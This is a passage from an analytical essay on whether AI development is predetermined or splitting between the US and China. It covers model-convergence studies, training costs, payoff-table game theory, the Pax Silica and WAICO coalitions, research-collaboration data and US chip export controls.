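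The history of AI is also in dispute. Drago says that Google did not maximise its profits by publishing the transformer, that donors funded OpenAI without expecting a return, and that most people at OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to succeed. He thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. Dafoe says that the main ideas behind neural networks had to wait for cheap computing, which lets any doctoral student experiment, so somebody would have made the breakthroughs soon enough. If Dafoe is right, choices mostly changed the timing, which is the weak reading of "decide".

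*Water Above the Ocean*, an essay by a self-described technodeterminist, accepts that the destination may be fixed but argues that the route still matters. In its example, Britain was always going to lose its empire, but America became independent quickly, Canada and Australia gradually, and India amid violence that displaced millions. This is an objection to Dafoe as well as Mechanize, because whether AI systems connect over the next few decades may be part of the route rather than the destination.

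*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that people who expect AI to transform society feel pressure to develop it first, which can add to the competition. If so, some of the force Dafoe describes comes from people's beliefs about AI and might weaken if those beliefs changed.

### Whether models grow alike

If problems tend to have one efficient solution, models from different developers should come to resemble one another. Researchers have looked for this resemblance inside the models. A model turns each input, such as a picture or a caption, into a long list of numbers, which we can think of as a position in space. Inputs that the model treats as related lie close together.

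In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models. The more capable the language model, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the pictures. They proposed that capable models are converging on a shared representation of reality, an idea they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the test with 1,024 captioned pictures and 204 pairs of models. They found two ways large models can look alike by accident. Large models use longer lists of numbers, which raise some similarity scores even when the numbers are random. They also have more layers, so researchers have more pairs of layers to compare when they report the best match.

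To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, and recalculated the score each time. Let t be the level that about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and let s be the raw score. The corrected score is (s − t)/(1 − t), or zero if s is below t. For example, if t is 0.50, a raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.20.

Before the correction, a standard measure of overall similarity called CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability. After the correction, this fell to 0.45. Another measure, which counts how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in each model, still had a correlation of about 0.85 with ability. So the better models are more alike in which things they treat as related, but most of the evidence for a single shared arrangement disappears.

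*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this result understates the agreement. CKA depends on distances and the neighbour measure ignores them, so the two differ in more than scale. The paper joins all the items in each model into one tree with the shortest possible total length, then counts the links that two models share. This measure covers the whole arrangement but ignores exact distances. The overlap generally grew with the models' capacity, even after correction, but the trend flattened as the distances were required to match more closely.

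Models may also represent a problem similarly and then diverge as they produce an answer. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 16 language models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. In each model, they found the first layer where a simple test could predict, better than chance, whether the answer would be right. The average similarity between models' internal representations, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. The models were also more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on those that most solved (0.830), although the reverse was true for mathematics.

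Usama and Chang found that untrained models scored 0.864 with one another and trained ones only 0.612, and they conclude that much of the similarity comes from architecture. But they used CKA without the correction, so the chance effects that Gröger and colleagues identified may have inflated their higher scores. The drop from 0.875 to 0.274 is harder to explain that way, because it occurs within the same models on the same problems.

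The similarity extends to what models write. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They report that different models' answers were 71% to 82% similar on average. The figure for DeepSeek-V3, from China, and OpenAI's GPT-4o was 81%. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models seemed to give two kinds of answer, one about rivers and the other about weavers.

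Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, could not reproduce the two groups of metaphors. Of 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river, 13.6% compared it to a weaver, and the rest used many rarer metaphors. In a set of the original team's own answers, weaving accounted for 3.3%. These results don't show more variety, since one dominant metaphor is more uniform than two. However, time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tested.

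Their objection to the baseline is more serious. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. The current version of their paper says that this is not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs passed the original study's similarity threshold of 0.8. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so the new baseline does not account for all of the similarity.

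People might also give similar answers to the same request, and neither team collected human answers. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) includes them and reports that models' answers to creative prompts are much more alike than people's, even after allowing for models from the same family and for differences in how people and models structure their answers.

Better models do seem to be growing alike in some respects, but this is weaker evidence for determinism than it looks. Hall and Héroult's example supports determinism because neither knew of the other's work, whereas AI developers read one another's papers, hire one another's staff and train on much of the same internet text. Most of them also use the transformer, which Google published in 2017. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models' similar answers may come from shared data or from training on other models' output. Copying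 could make models alike even if there were many good ways to build one, and the likeness might then fade if companies stopped publishing. Testing this properly would require leading developers who had worked in isolation, and there don't appear to be any.

### The cost of frontier training

Competition may also limit how many companies can build the most capable models. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), Ben Cottier, Besiroglu of Mechanize and others estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. If that trend continued, the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

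Smaller developers such as Humain already have far less hardware than the leading labs. Researchers are scarce too. According to Drago, Meta offered one researcher $1 billion and reportedly had to add $500 million after they refused.

A developer pays for training once, however many people use the model. A billion-dollar training run costs one dollar per user if the model has a billion users, and a hundred dollars per user if it has ten million. The larger supplier can therefore charge less, attract more users and pay for the next model. These economies of scale favour a few big companies.

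How many suppliers can survive depends on revenue as well as cost. Suppose suppliers equally split $20 billion a year from AI sales, after the expense of running the models, and each spends $4 billion a year to keep up with the frontier. Five suppliers can break even. If the cost of keeping up doubles and sales income doesn't, there is room for only two, but if both double, there is still room for five. Rising training costs therefore reduce the number of suppliers only when they grow faster than revenue.

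Governments can also pay to keep a national supplier in business, especially if they distrust the country where its competitors are based. A company can avoid most of the training cost by starting from someone else's model, as Humain did with MiniMax's M3. High training costs limit who can build a frontier model from scratch much more than who can run a capable one.

### Similar telephones, separate networks

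Even if competition makes AI systems alike, it may not determine who controls them or whether they connect. This happened with the telephone, perhaps the most striking case of simultaneous invention that Barnett and colleagues use. If Gray had won the patent, Americans would still have had telephones, but a different company would probably have controlled them.

Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and thousands of independent companies then started telephone services with much the same equipment. Bell's company generally refused to connect its customers to theirs, so in many American cities a business that wanted to reach everyone had to rent two telephones. AT&T, by then the parent company, didn't agree to let the independents use its long-distance lines until 1913, under threat of antitrust action.

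A determinist can answer that the telephone networks eventually joined because customers wanted to reach one another. AI systems may join for the same reason. But the telephone companies took about twenty years and needed government pressure, and AT&T kept most of the control.

DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o can write nearly the same advertisement without exchanging any data. This similarity leaves each model's owner with somewhat less power, because a customer who loses access to one model can switch to the other. But switching doesn't help a customer in Saudi Arabia whose chips for running either model need a licence from Washington.

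## The case that rivalry between the United States and China splits AI

Washington's chip licences matter to Saudi Arabia because almost no one else sells chips as good in such numbers. China's government fears similar dependence on another country. So does the US government, because American industry relies on China for many of the minerals used in electronics. According to the rivalry argument, these fears are enough to split AI in two, even where engineering and commerce favour convergence.

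The argument assumes that AI adds to military and economic strength, so neither power can risk falling far behind. A country that buys a necessary part from its rival may lose access to it in a crisis. Each power therefore builds its own supply chain and recruits other countries to join it. That makes the rival feel less safe and gives it a reason to do the same, which political scientists call a security dilemma. New leaders in Washington or Beijing would have the same fears. On this account, competition makes countries refuse to share technology, whereas Barnett and colleagues expect it to make them adopt the same technology.

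### What each government fears

NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* prints the declaration that members of Pax Silica, the US-led coalition, sign. Members affirm that economic security requires "reducing coercive dependencies" and that they should protect sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern". The declaration doesn't name China, but US officials have in mind a recent example of Chinese coercion. China used its near-monopolies over critical minerals to retaliate in the tariff war that Donald Trump launched in 2025, according to AsiaOne's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), a Reuters report.

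The declaration also objects to state-backed overcapacity and dumping. Subsidised factories that undercut everyone else can leave buyers with a single supplier. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told the Senate in June 2026 that American leadership "is not permanent", as The Loop reports. US officials and companies also accuse Chinese developers of copying abilities from American models on a large scale, which Beijing denies.

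Chinese officials begin their case with the chips and chipmaking machines that the United States won't sell them. They accuse Washington of seeking a monopoly on AI, according to Fortune's *As the US and China divide the world into AI blocs* (2026). Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. In the same month, China presented a paper at the United Nations on "digital sovereignty", by which it means every country's right to choose its own path of technological development. Cai (2026), of Fudan University in Shanghai, writes in *Triadic Contest* that export controls have intensified China's drive for self-reliance and that China suspects that Western rules conceal an effort to contain it.

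Each government can point to something the other has done, so neither has much reason to trust the other's assurances. Both are less open about the leverage they hope to gain. Washington wants its partners to depend less on China, often by buying American products. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that the popularity of Chinese open-source models gives Beijing a chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Beijing is also considering limits on foreign access to some of its best models, which is hard to reconcile with Xi's praise for open source.

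### Two payoff tables

Whether the two governments still have a choice despite these fears depends on how each ranks the possible outcomes. Suppose each can either stay open, trading and sharing technology with the other, or split, building a separate system and shutting the other out. The numbers below are the value each government places on each outcome, safety included. The US payoff comes first.

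| Table 1 | China stays open | China splits |
|---|---|---|
| **US stays open** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US splits** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China stays open, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by splitting and 3 by staying open. If China splits, the United States gets 2 by splitting and 1 by staying open. The United States does better by splitting in both cases, and so does China, so they end up with 2 each although both would prefer the 3 from mutual openness. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't help, because a government certain that the other would stay open would still split. The 4 might represent the position of a country that can still buy its rival's minerals and sell in its rival's market but no longer needs either.

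| Table 2 | China stays open | China splits |
|---|---|---|
| **US stays open** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US splits** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

With these payoffs, each government wants to do whatever the other does, so mutual openness and mutual splitting are both stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Let p be the probability US officials assign to China staying open. Staying open is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p to the United States on average, and splitting is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, so openness is better when p is above one half. A treaty, an inspection scheme or a few years of reliable trade could change the outcome by raising p from 40% to 60%, though a single broken promise could reverse that change.

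The strong claim that rivalry decides the matter requires only one of the two governments to have the payoffs in Table 1. Suppose US officials have those payoffs and Chinese officials have the ones in Table 2. The United States splits whatever China does, so China gets 2 by splitting and 1 by staying open, and it splits too. Chinese officials could then sincerely say that they would have preferred openness. The same is true with the countries reversed.

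Two governments with the payoffs in Table 1 might still cooperate if they face the same decision every year. Suppose each stays open until the other splits, and then splits for good. A government that breaks this arrangement gains 1 in the first year (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later year (2 instead of 3). If it values each year at a fraction d of the year before, the later losses add up to d/(1 − d), which is more than the gain when d is above one half. So two fairly patient governments could keep AI open. But this works only if a government can survive the other's first betrayal. Being able to retaliate a year later will do little to reassure officials who fear losing their chips or minerals in the middle of a war.

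### Which table fits

Official speeches are poor evidence on this. In both tables, a government benefits when its rival stays open, whatever it does itself, so it has a reason to praise openness. Xi's wish for AI to be "a symphony of international cooperation" fits either table. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins", quoted in Fortune, is a slogan, but it fits Table 1 somewhat better because it describes a contest with one prize.

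It would be more informative to see what a government does when it expects its rival to stay open, but neither government seems to have been confident of the other's openness in recent years, so we can't observe this. Chinese companies were eager to buy advanced American chips when Washington restricted sales, which seems to fit Table 1, but China was not fully open either. It had kept out many American internet services for years, and its industrial plans already called for replacing foreign chips.

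US policy towards India suggests that rivalry with China leaves Washington some freedom in how it deals with other countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule made India's access to advanced chips depend on licences. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May, and in February 2026 India joined Pax Silica, whose members speak of giving trusted partners the "full stack" of AI technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls this a volte-face. Washington was trying to hold back China throughout, yet within about a year it went from treating India as a risk to treating it as a partner.

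Decisions by third parties can also change the payoffs. Suppose that splitting alone in Table 1 yields 2.5 instead of 4, because other countries refuse to join a coalition that excludes the rival and companies lose sales. A government that expects its rival to stay open then does better by staying open too, which yields 3. If p is the probability that the rival stays open, openness yields 1 + 2p on average and splitting yields 2 + 0.5p, so openness is better when p is above two thirds. Both governments can therefore stay open, but only if each trusts the other that much.

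Companies have reasons to resist a split. Qi and Yin (2026), in *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble*, cite Wall Street Journal reports that Apple has been testing memory chips from two Chinese makers, possibly for devices it sells in China. AI data centres had bought so much memory that chips were scarce and expensive. The US commerce secretary said the administration did not want Apple to buy from China. The shortage was real, although Qi and Yin write for the state-run Global Times, which has good reason to stress the harm a split would do to companies.

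The answer probably also depends on the subject. Table 1 seems roughly right for advanced chips and critical minerals, since a power that controls them alone gains leverage. It fits accidents less well, because if a model is dangerously unreliable, neither government gains much by keeping the other from learning how to test for the fault. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, writes in DigiChina that AI safety may be one of the few areas where American and Chinese interests are starting to overlap, and that the two governments were shaping a dialogue on AI in July 2026. Cai proposes a "managed contest", in which the powers keep competing but agree on a few shared safeguards.

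### Pax Silica and WAICO

The United States inaugurated Pax Silica on 12 December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Singapore and other partners. Its declaration covers the whole supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models, but is not binding. By late June 2026 it had 24 signatories. In the same week, 35 countries signed a second declaration, on AI opportunity. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), they committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. Washington was therefore seeking agreement on AI rules as well as supply chains.

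China answered with WAICO. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The next day Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes over five years, centres for AI applications with regional bodies such as the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. A month later WAICO had 38 members, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). Schaefer thinks China's offer is more attractive than most. But she notes that China's earlier attempts to found organisations for governing technology mostly did poorly, and she wants a broader range of countries to sign before she believes in this one.

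The coalitions offer mostly different things. No technical barrier would stop a country from selling minerals through Pax Silica and sending its civil servants to Shanghai for training. In August, however, Reuters obtained a draft letter from the US State Department to the 35 signatories of the June declaration. The letter says that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and rules out belonging to both Pax Silica and initiatives whose expectations conflict with it. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not find out when the department would send it or whether the text would change first.

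By October the State Department was making a similar demand in public. It told the Associated Press, in a report Fortune carried, that countries cannot be trusted partners while "substantively engaging" in initiatives that advance a competing vision. This wording is softer than the draft's, because a government could argue that attending WAICO's meetings is not substantive engagement. The Chinese embassy in Washington replied that the two powers should combine their strengths instead of guarding against each other. Li Yong, a trade specialist whom Qi and Yin quote, accused Washington of drawing a "digital curtain" through the world market.

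Pax Silica gained its 26th signatory on 23 October, when Paraguay joined, offering hydropower and minerals (The Rio Times, *Paraguay Joins US AI Pact as Member No. 26*, 2026). On 15 November ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to protect AI technology from unauthorised transfer and misuse. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. China's Science and Technology Daily calls the group an "exclusive small circle" in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026).

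So far the coalition has produced more declarations than money. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). The department also planned to spend up to $50 million on an AI system for checking cargo, beginning in Panama, but Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won the contract. By comparison, one investment deal between Kazakhstan's government and partners including Nvidia is worth up to $10 billion, forty times the intended fund. Private contracts like this may bind a country to American technology more tightly than signing a declaration.

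### Countries that hedge

Kazakhstan has hedged most boldly between the two powers. Its AI minister signed it up to Pax Silica in Washington in June and to WAICO in Shanghai about three weeks later. Both powers want its critical minerals and its cheap electricity for data centres. Along with the Nvidia deal, it received a record $2.8 billion of direct investment from China in 2025. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* explains that the country needs technology from both powers and also wants to help write the rules. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told the Shanghai conference that every country should be able to do more than consume AI made elsewhere.

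Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, considers Kazakhstan's position precarious. Reuters reported that its membership of both coalitions had alarmed Washington, but US pressure had not obviously forced a decision by 9 November, when Kemelova's *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026) still described partnerships with both sides. Reuters in August and RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* in September identified no other state in both coalitions, so the claim in Voronoi's *The AI Cold War* (2026) that a handful have joined both seems mistaken, or at least premature.

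Other countries hedge without belonging to both coalitions. Singapore has formally chosen a side, having helped to launch Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration. But in late 2025 its national AI programme released a language model for Southeast Asia built on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A government can evidently accept American security commitments and use Chinese models at the same time, as long as membership doesn't depend on which models it uses.

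Indonesia has publicly leaned the other way. Voronoi places it in WAICO, which would put the world's main source of nickel on China's side. This is weak evidence, and Voronoi appears to be wrong about dual membership. In research, at least, Indonesia has strengthened its ties with both countries, working more with American scientists and exchanging more citations with Chinese ones.

The European Union has hedged by joining one coalition while trying to depend on it less. The Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June 2026, after disagreements with France. It maintains in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) that membership will contribute to the EU's "tech sovereignty", and mentions a package of measures on the subject from a few weeks earlier that includes support for European chipmaking. Membership and tech sovereignty conflict only if Washington expects its partners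 to buy American, which the declaration leaves open. The Loop suspects that the first very large AI data centres in Europe will have neither European owners nor European funding, in which case the EU may have little control over the machines even though it sets the rules.

Hedging weakens the rivalry argument, but how much depends on how the United States responds. If it expels Kazakhstan and other hedging countries then pick a side, hedging will only have delayed their choice. If it tolerates these countries because it wants their minerals, a split between the United States and China need not divide everyone else.

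### Countries that build no frontier models

Both payoff tables have only two players, which many people think is accurate. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, argues that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a study from the Brussels research centre CERRE, describes middle powers such as Canada, Japan and Singapore as structurally constrained, because power over AI in their markets belongs largely to a few foreign companies and these countries can't match the two large powers' ambitions.

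They do have some influence through what they own. Paraguay has hydropower, Chile has copper and lithium, and Kazakhstan has minerals and spare electricity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says China has to court these "swing countries", as he calls them, because it lacks the strong network of allies that the United States has. A single country can get a better deal by wavering, as Kazakhstan has. To affect whether AI splits, many of them would have to refuse the choice together and lower the payoff from splitting alone, as the 2.5 does above.

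They would find this difficult, because each country gains by making its own deal. If twenty countries refuse to choose and Washington offers one of them a chip factory, that country benefits from accepting, and the other nineteen have slightly less bargaining power. CERRE recommends a more organised version, in which the EU and the middle powers form a "countermodel" with moderate state control and more competition among AI companies. Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters, though CERRE says they bear no responsibility for the report. A common rulebook could give these countries more bargaining power, but it would not supply them with advanced chips.

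Public opposition may also stop a government from building a site after it has signed a declaration. Pax Silica plans a technology hub in the Philippines about the size of 3,000 football fields, and tens of thousands of Filipinos have protested against it, according to Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*.

Countries can also stay out of both coalitions. According to Voronoi, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam had joined neither by late August 2026. Saudi Arabia's absence is consistent with Humain's use of both American chips and a Chinese model.

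Rivalry is making the two states more alike in how they treat their AI industries, even as they separate their supply chains. CERRE observes that the US government has moved away from a market-driven approach and is trying to influence the whole AI stack to beat China, which brings American policy closer to the Chinese model.

### Two million research papers

If rivalry is dividing AI, the split should show in research, where scientists are fairly free to choose their co-authors. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) examines 1,992,760 AI papers from 1990 to 2021 and 1.2 million other papers that cite them. For each year, it counts the papers that researchers from each pair of countries wrote together and how often researchers in the two countries cited each other.

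These counts can mislead, because a country that publishes a lot will have many joint papers with almost every other country. In 2021 French researchers wrote 198 papers with Italians and only 52 with Tunisians. But France accounted for about 5% of Italy's international collaborations and almost 15% of Tunisia's, so Tunisia had the closer tie to France.

To allow for size, Gallo and colleagues compared the real network with 500 random ones for each year. On average, the random networks preserve each country's number of partners and its total number of joint papers or citations. Which countries work together is otherwise left to chance. The strength of a tie is then

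z = (w − E)/σ,

where w is the actual number of joint papers, E is the average number in the random networks and σ is their standard deviation. Suppose that the random networks give two countries 1,000 joint papers on average, with a standard deviation of 800. If the countries really wrote 600, z is −0.5, and they collaborate less than their size would lead us to expect. Gallo and colleagues call a tie significant if z averages more than 2 over five years.

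Between 2017 and 2021 the United States had significant research ties with 46 countries on several continents, while China had them with only 17, mostly neighbours or long-standing partners such as Vietnam and Pakistan. The tie between the United States and China was not significant, and it had been weakening since 2000 in both joint papers and citations.

Even so, American and Chinese researchers have written more joint AI papers since 2008, and cited each other more, than those of any other two countries. Both numbers kept rising, but more slowly than the two countries' output would predict. For instance, if joint papers triple from 600 to 1,800 while the expected number grows from 1,000 to 6,000, collaboration has fallen from 60% of the expected level to 30%. This percentage measures whether the two research communities favour each other, and it can fall even while contact between them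 grows.

The divergence was under way in the 2000s, so neither the China Initiative nor the broad US controls on advanced chips can have started it. The China Initiative, under which the US Justice Department investigated researchers with links to China, ran from 2018 to 2022 and may have accelerated the divergence. The chip controls date from October 2022, after the data end.

But the timing fits the rivalry argument almost as poorly. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 with American support, when AI was hardly a strategic priority for either government. Gallo and colleagues also find the same pattern in Europe, where there is no comparable rivalry. The most productive European countries have all been diverging from one another while growing closer to their smaller neighbours. Perhaps big research communities rely less on each other as they grow, since their members can find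 more partners at home and in smaller countries. If so, some of the distance between American and Chinese researchers would have appeared without the rivalry.

Gallo and colleagues then sorted the 30 most productive countries by how their ties with the two powers changed between 2000 and 2021. The table lists the countries they name.

| Change in research ties, 2000–2021 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Closer to the US, further from China | United Kingdom, Germany |
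| Closer to both | France, Italy, Netherlands, Canada, Japan, Israel |
| Closer to China, no clear trend with the US | Australia, Brazil, Russia, Spain and others |
| Closer to China, further from the US | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |

The grouping stayed mostly the same when Gallo and colleagues corrected for extra variation in the random networks, though Australia moved closer to both powers and Russia moved away from the United States. The table shows the direction of change, not the strength of the ties. India's tie with the United States, for example, weakened sharply but was still significant at the end of the period.

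India, Singapore and South Korea had all moved closer to China in research, but all three signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026. Two decades of changing research ties evidently did not determine which coalition their governments joined. The data end before the chip controls, ChatGPT and both coalitions, so they don't show whether scientists in these countries have since followed their governments towards the United States.

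## The case that hardware divides while models spread

Alicia García-Herrero argues in a September 2026 commentary for Caixin Global that a division of AI between the two powers can hold for chips but not for models. She is chief economist for Asia-Pacific at the bank Natixis and a senior fellow at the Brussels think tank Bruegel. Her view differs from the rivalry argument, in which AI either divides or stays whole as a single thing.

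On her account, a layer can split if a single actor can control something that everyone working in it needs. Hardware meets this condition because very few companies can make advanced chips, the lithography machines that print their circuits, or the high-bandwidth memory that feeds them data. These are physical objects, so officials can count them and stop them at a border. The United States and its partners can therefore keep the best hardware out of China, which gives China a strong reason to build its own.

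Nobody has that kind of control over models. Developers worldwide have downloaded open-weight models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, and the companies that published them can't take the copies back. A government that wanted to stop people using them would have to police every developer and business. The abilities of closed models also spread through distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. García-Herrero thinks this leaves almost no trace. So even cutting foreign users off from a closed model, as happened with Fable 5 in June, doesn't keep its abilities inside the border.

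### Why she thinks this is the worst of both

García-Herrero expects hardware to split into two systems while AI models continue to spread between them. Everyone would then pay for two chip systems, two sets of standards and duplicate infrastructure, but neither the United States nor China would get the security it wanted, because models would still cross the border. She gives Singapore as an example, saying that Washington assured it in May that joining Pax Silica did not oblige it to choose between the two countries, but was telling it to choose by August. Banning Chinese models would damage Singapore's economy, and she doubts that a ban would work.

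The economics paper *AI in a Fragmenting World* supports her view of the downsides of fragmentation, which it links to higher trade costs and a slower spread of AI between countries.

Her argument about security is weaker, because security can mean several things. A government that fears losing its chip supply in a war is safer with its own factories, even if every model leaks. A government that wants to limit how much AI its rival can run may partly succeed by withholding chips, even if models spread. Divided hardware and spreading models are the worst of both worlds only if the main aim was to keep AI abilities secret.

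### How the chip controls work

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists products that companies need a licence to ship to certain countries. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American software or equipment, which includes nearly all advanced chips. This lets Washington stop a factory in Taiwan from supplying a Chinese customer.

Whether a chip needs a licence depends mainly on its total processing performance:

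TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is about 15,800 (990 × 16). Since October 2023, any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more has needed a US licence for export to China. Nvidia designed the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,400, to stay under the limits.

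US policy has changed direction several times since the first broad controls of October 2022. In April 2025 the Trump administration extended the licence requirement to the H20, and in July it reversed that decision. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. On the same day, the Justice Department said it had shut down a network that smuggled H100s and H200s to China.

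That network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips, which would be about 5,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. The range is so wide because nobody tracks most chips after the first sale. García-Herrero is right that officials can count chips, but they can count them much better at the factory than after they have been resold.

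Renting was a simpler way round the rules. A Chinese company that couldn't import Nvidia's chips could rent them in a data centre in, say, Malaysia, and send the results back to China. In November 2026 BIS (2026) issued a rule to close this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre now needs a licence for advanced chips if it uses them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China.

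The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because US officials think buyers there may pass them on. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt, which gives American cloud companies an advantage in all five countries. BIS released the rule on 15 November, the day Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration. The rule took effect four days later, so nobody can yet measure its effects.

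### Chinese chips under the controls

Nvidia has about half of the world's installed AI chips and as much as two thirds of the computing capacity, according to *Stack battles* (García-Herrero and Martens, 2026). If both figures are right, the average Nvidia chip has about twice the computing capacity of the average chip from other companies. The research group Epoch AI found in early 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI supercomputers it could identify and China had about 15%, though its list covered only a fraction of the world's total.

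Nvidia is retreating in China. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reports that Huawei and Cambricon are set to dominate sales of chips for AI servers there. *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, from Tom's Hardware, gives analysts' forecast of the Chinese share. Chinese companies could reach 90% simply because foreign suppliers have left, even if the market is desperately short of chips, so the forecast does not show that China will have enough.

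There are good signs that chips are in short supply. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September Huawei announced the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, would arrive three quarters early, but admitted that supply cannot keep up with demand. Memory is also a difficulty, because no Chinese manufacturer yet makes high-bandwidth memory in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei sells chips with its own version of this memory but doesn't name the source.

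Huawei makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its 2025 CloudMatrix system joins 384 processors and delivers about 1.7 times as much computing as Nvidia's 72-processor GB200 system, but draws about four times as much power. It therefore uses about 2.3 times as much energy for each calculation. García-Herrero and Martens give a range of two to four times for Huawei's chips in general. The extra energy use is less of a burden in China than it would be in Europe because China's electricity is cheap and subsidised.

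The software gap is closing faster. Most AI developers write in PyTorch, a free framework that all the main chip companies help run, and PyTorch translates their programs into instructions for Nvidia's CUDA. Huawei has released a plugin that lets ordinary PyTorch code run on its Ascend chips, and in August 2025 it said it would publish the code of CANN, its alternative to CUDA. DeepSeek has built its models to run on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. According to the Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026), Huawei aims to be able to run every AI model.

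Developers still complain that CANN is hard to use. But if Huawei succeeds, the hardware split will be milder than García-Herrero describes. China and the United States would have separate chip suppliers, closed to one another, but a program written for one side's chips would run on the other's with little extra work.

### Whether the controls slowed China or hastened its self-reliance

Reuters takes the first view in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026), reporting that the controls have so far helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, though Chinese companies are finding workarounds. García-Herrero and Martens provide evidence for the second. They say the controls and Beijing's own incentives gave Huawei a captive market, in which customers who would have preferred Nvidia had to buy Huawei's chips despite their faults.

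Both can be true, because the controls cut imports immediately but raise domestic production only gradually. Suppose that without controls, China would import 80 units of computing a year and initially make another 20, with domestic production growing by 25% a year. With controls, it imports only 10, but domestic production grows faster. The table shows how much computing China adds each year.

| Year | No controls | Controls, home output grows 50% a year | Controls, home output grows 35% a year |
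|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 129 | 111 | 76 |
| 5 | 141 | 162 | 100 |
| 8 | 199 | 523 | 231 |

If China's domestic output grows by 50% a year, the controls begin to backfire in year 5, and by year 7 China has made up everything it missed. At 35%, they don't begin to do so until year 8. These numbers are invented, but they show that the disagreement is about how fast Chinese production will grow, which depends heavily on separate controls on chipmaking machines and software.

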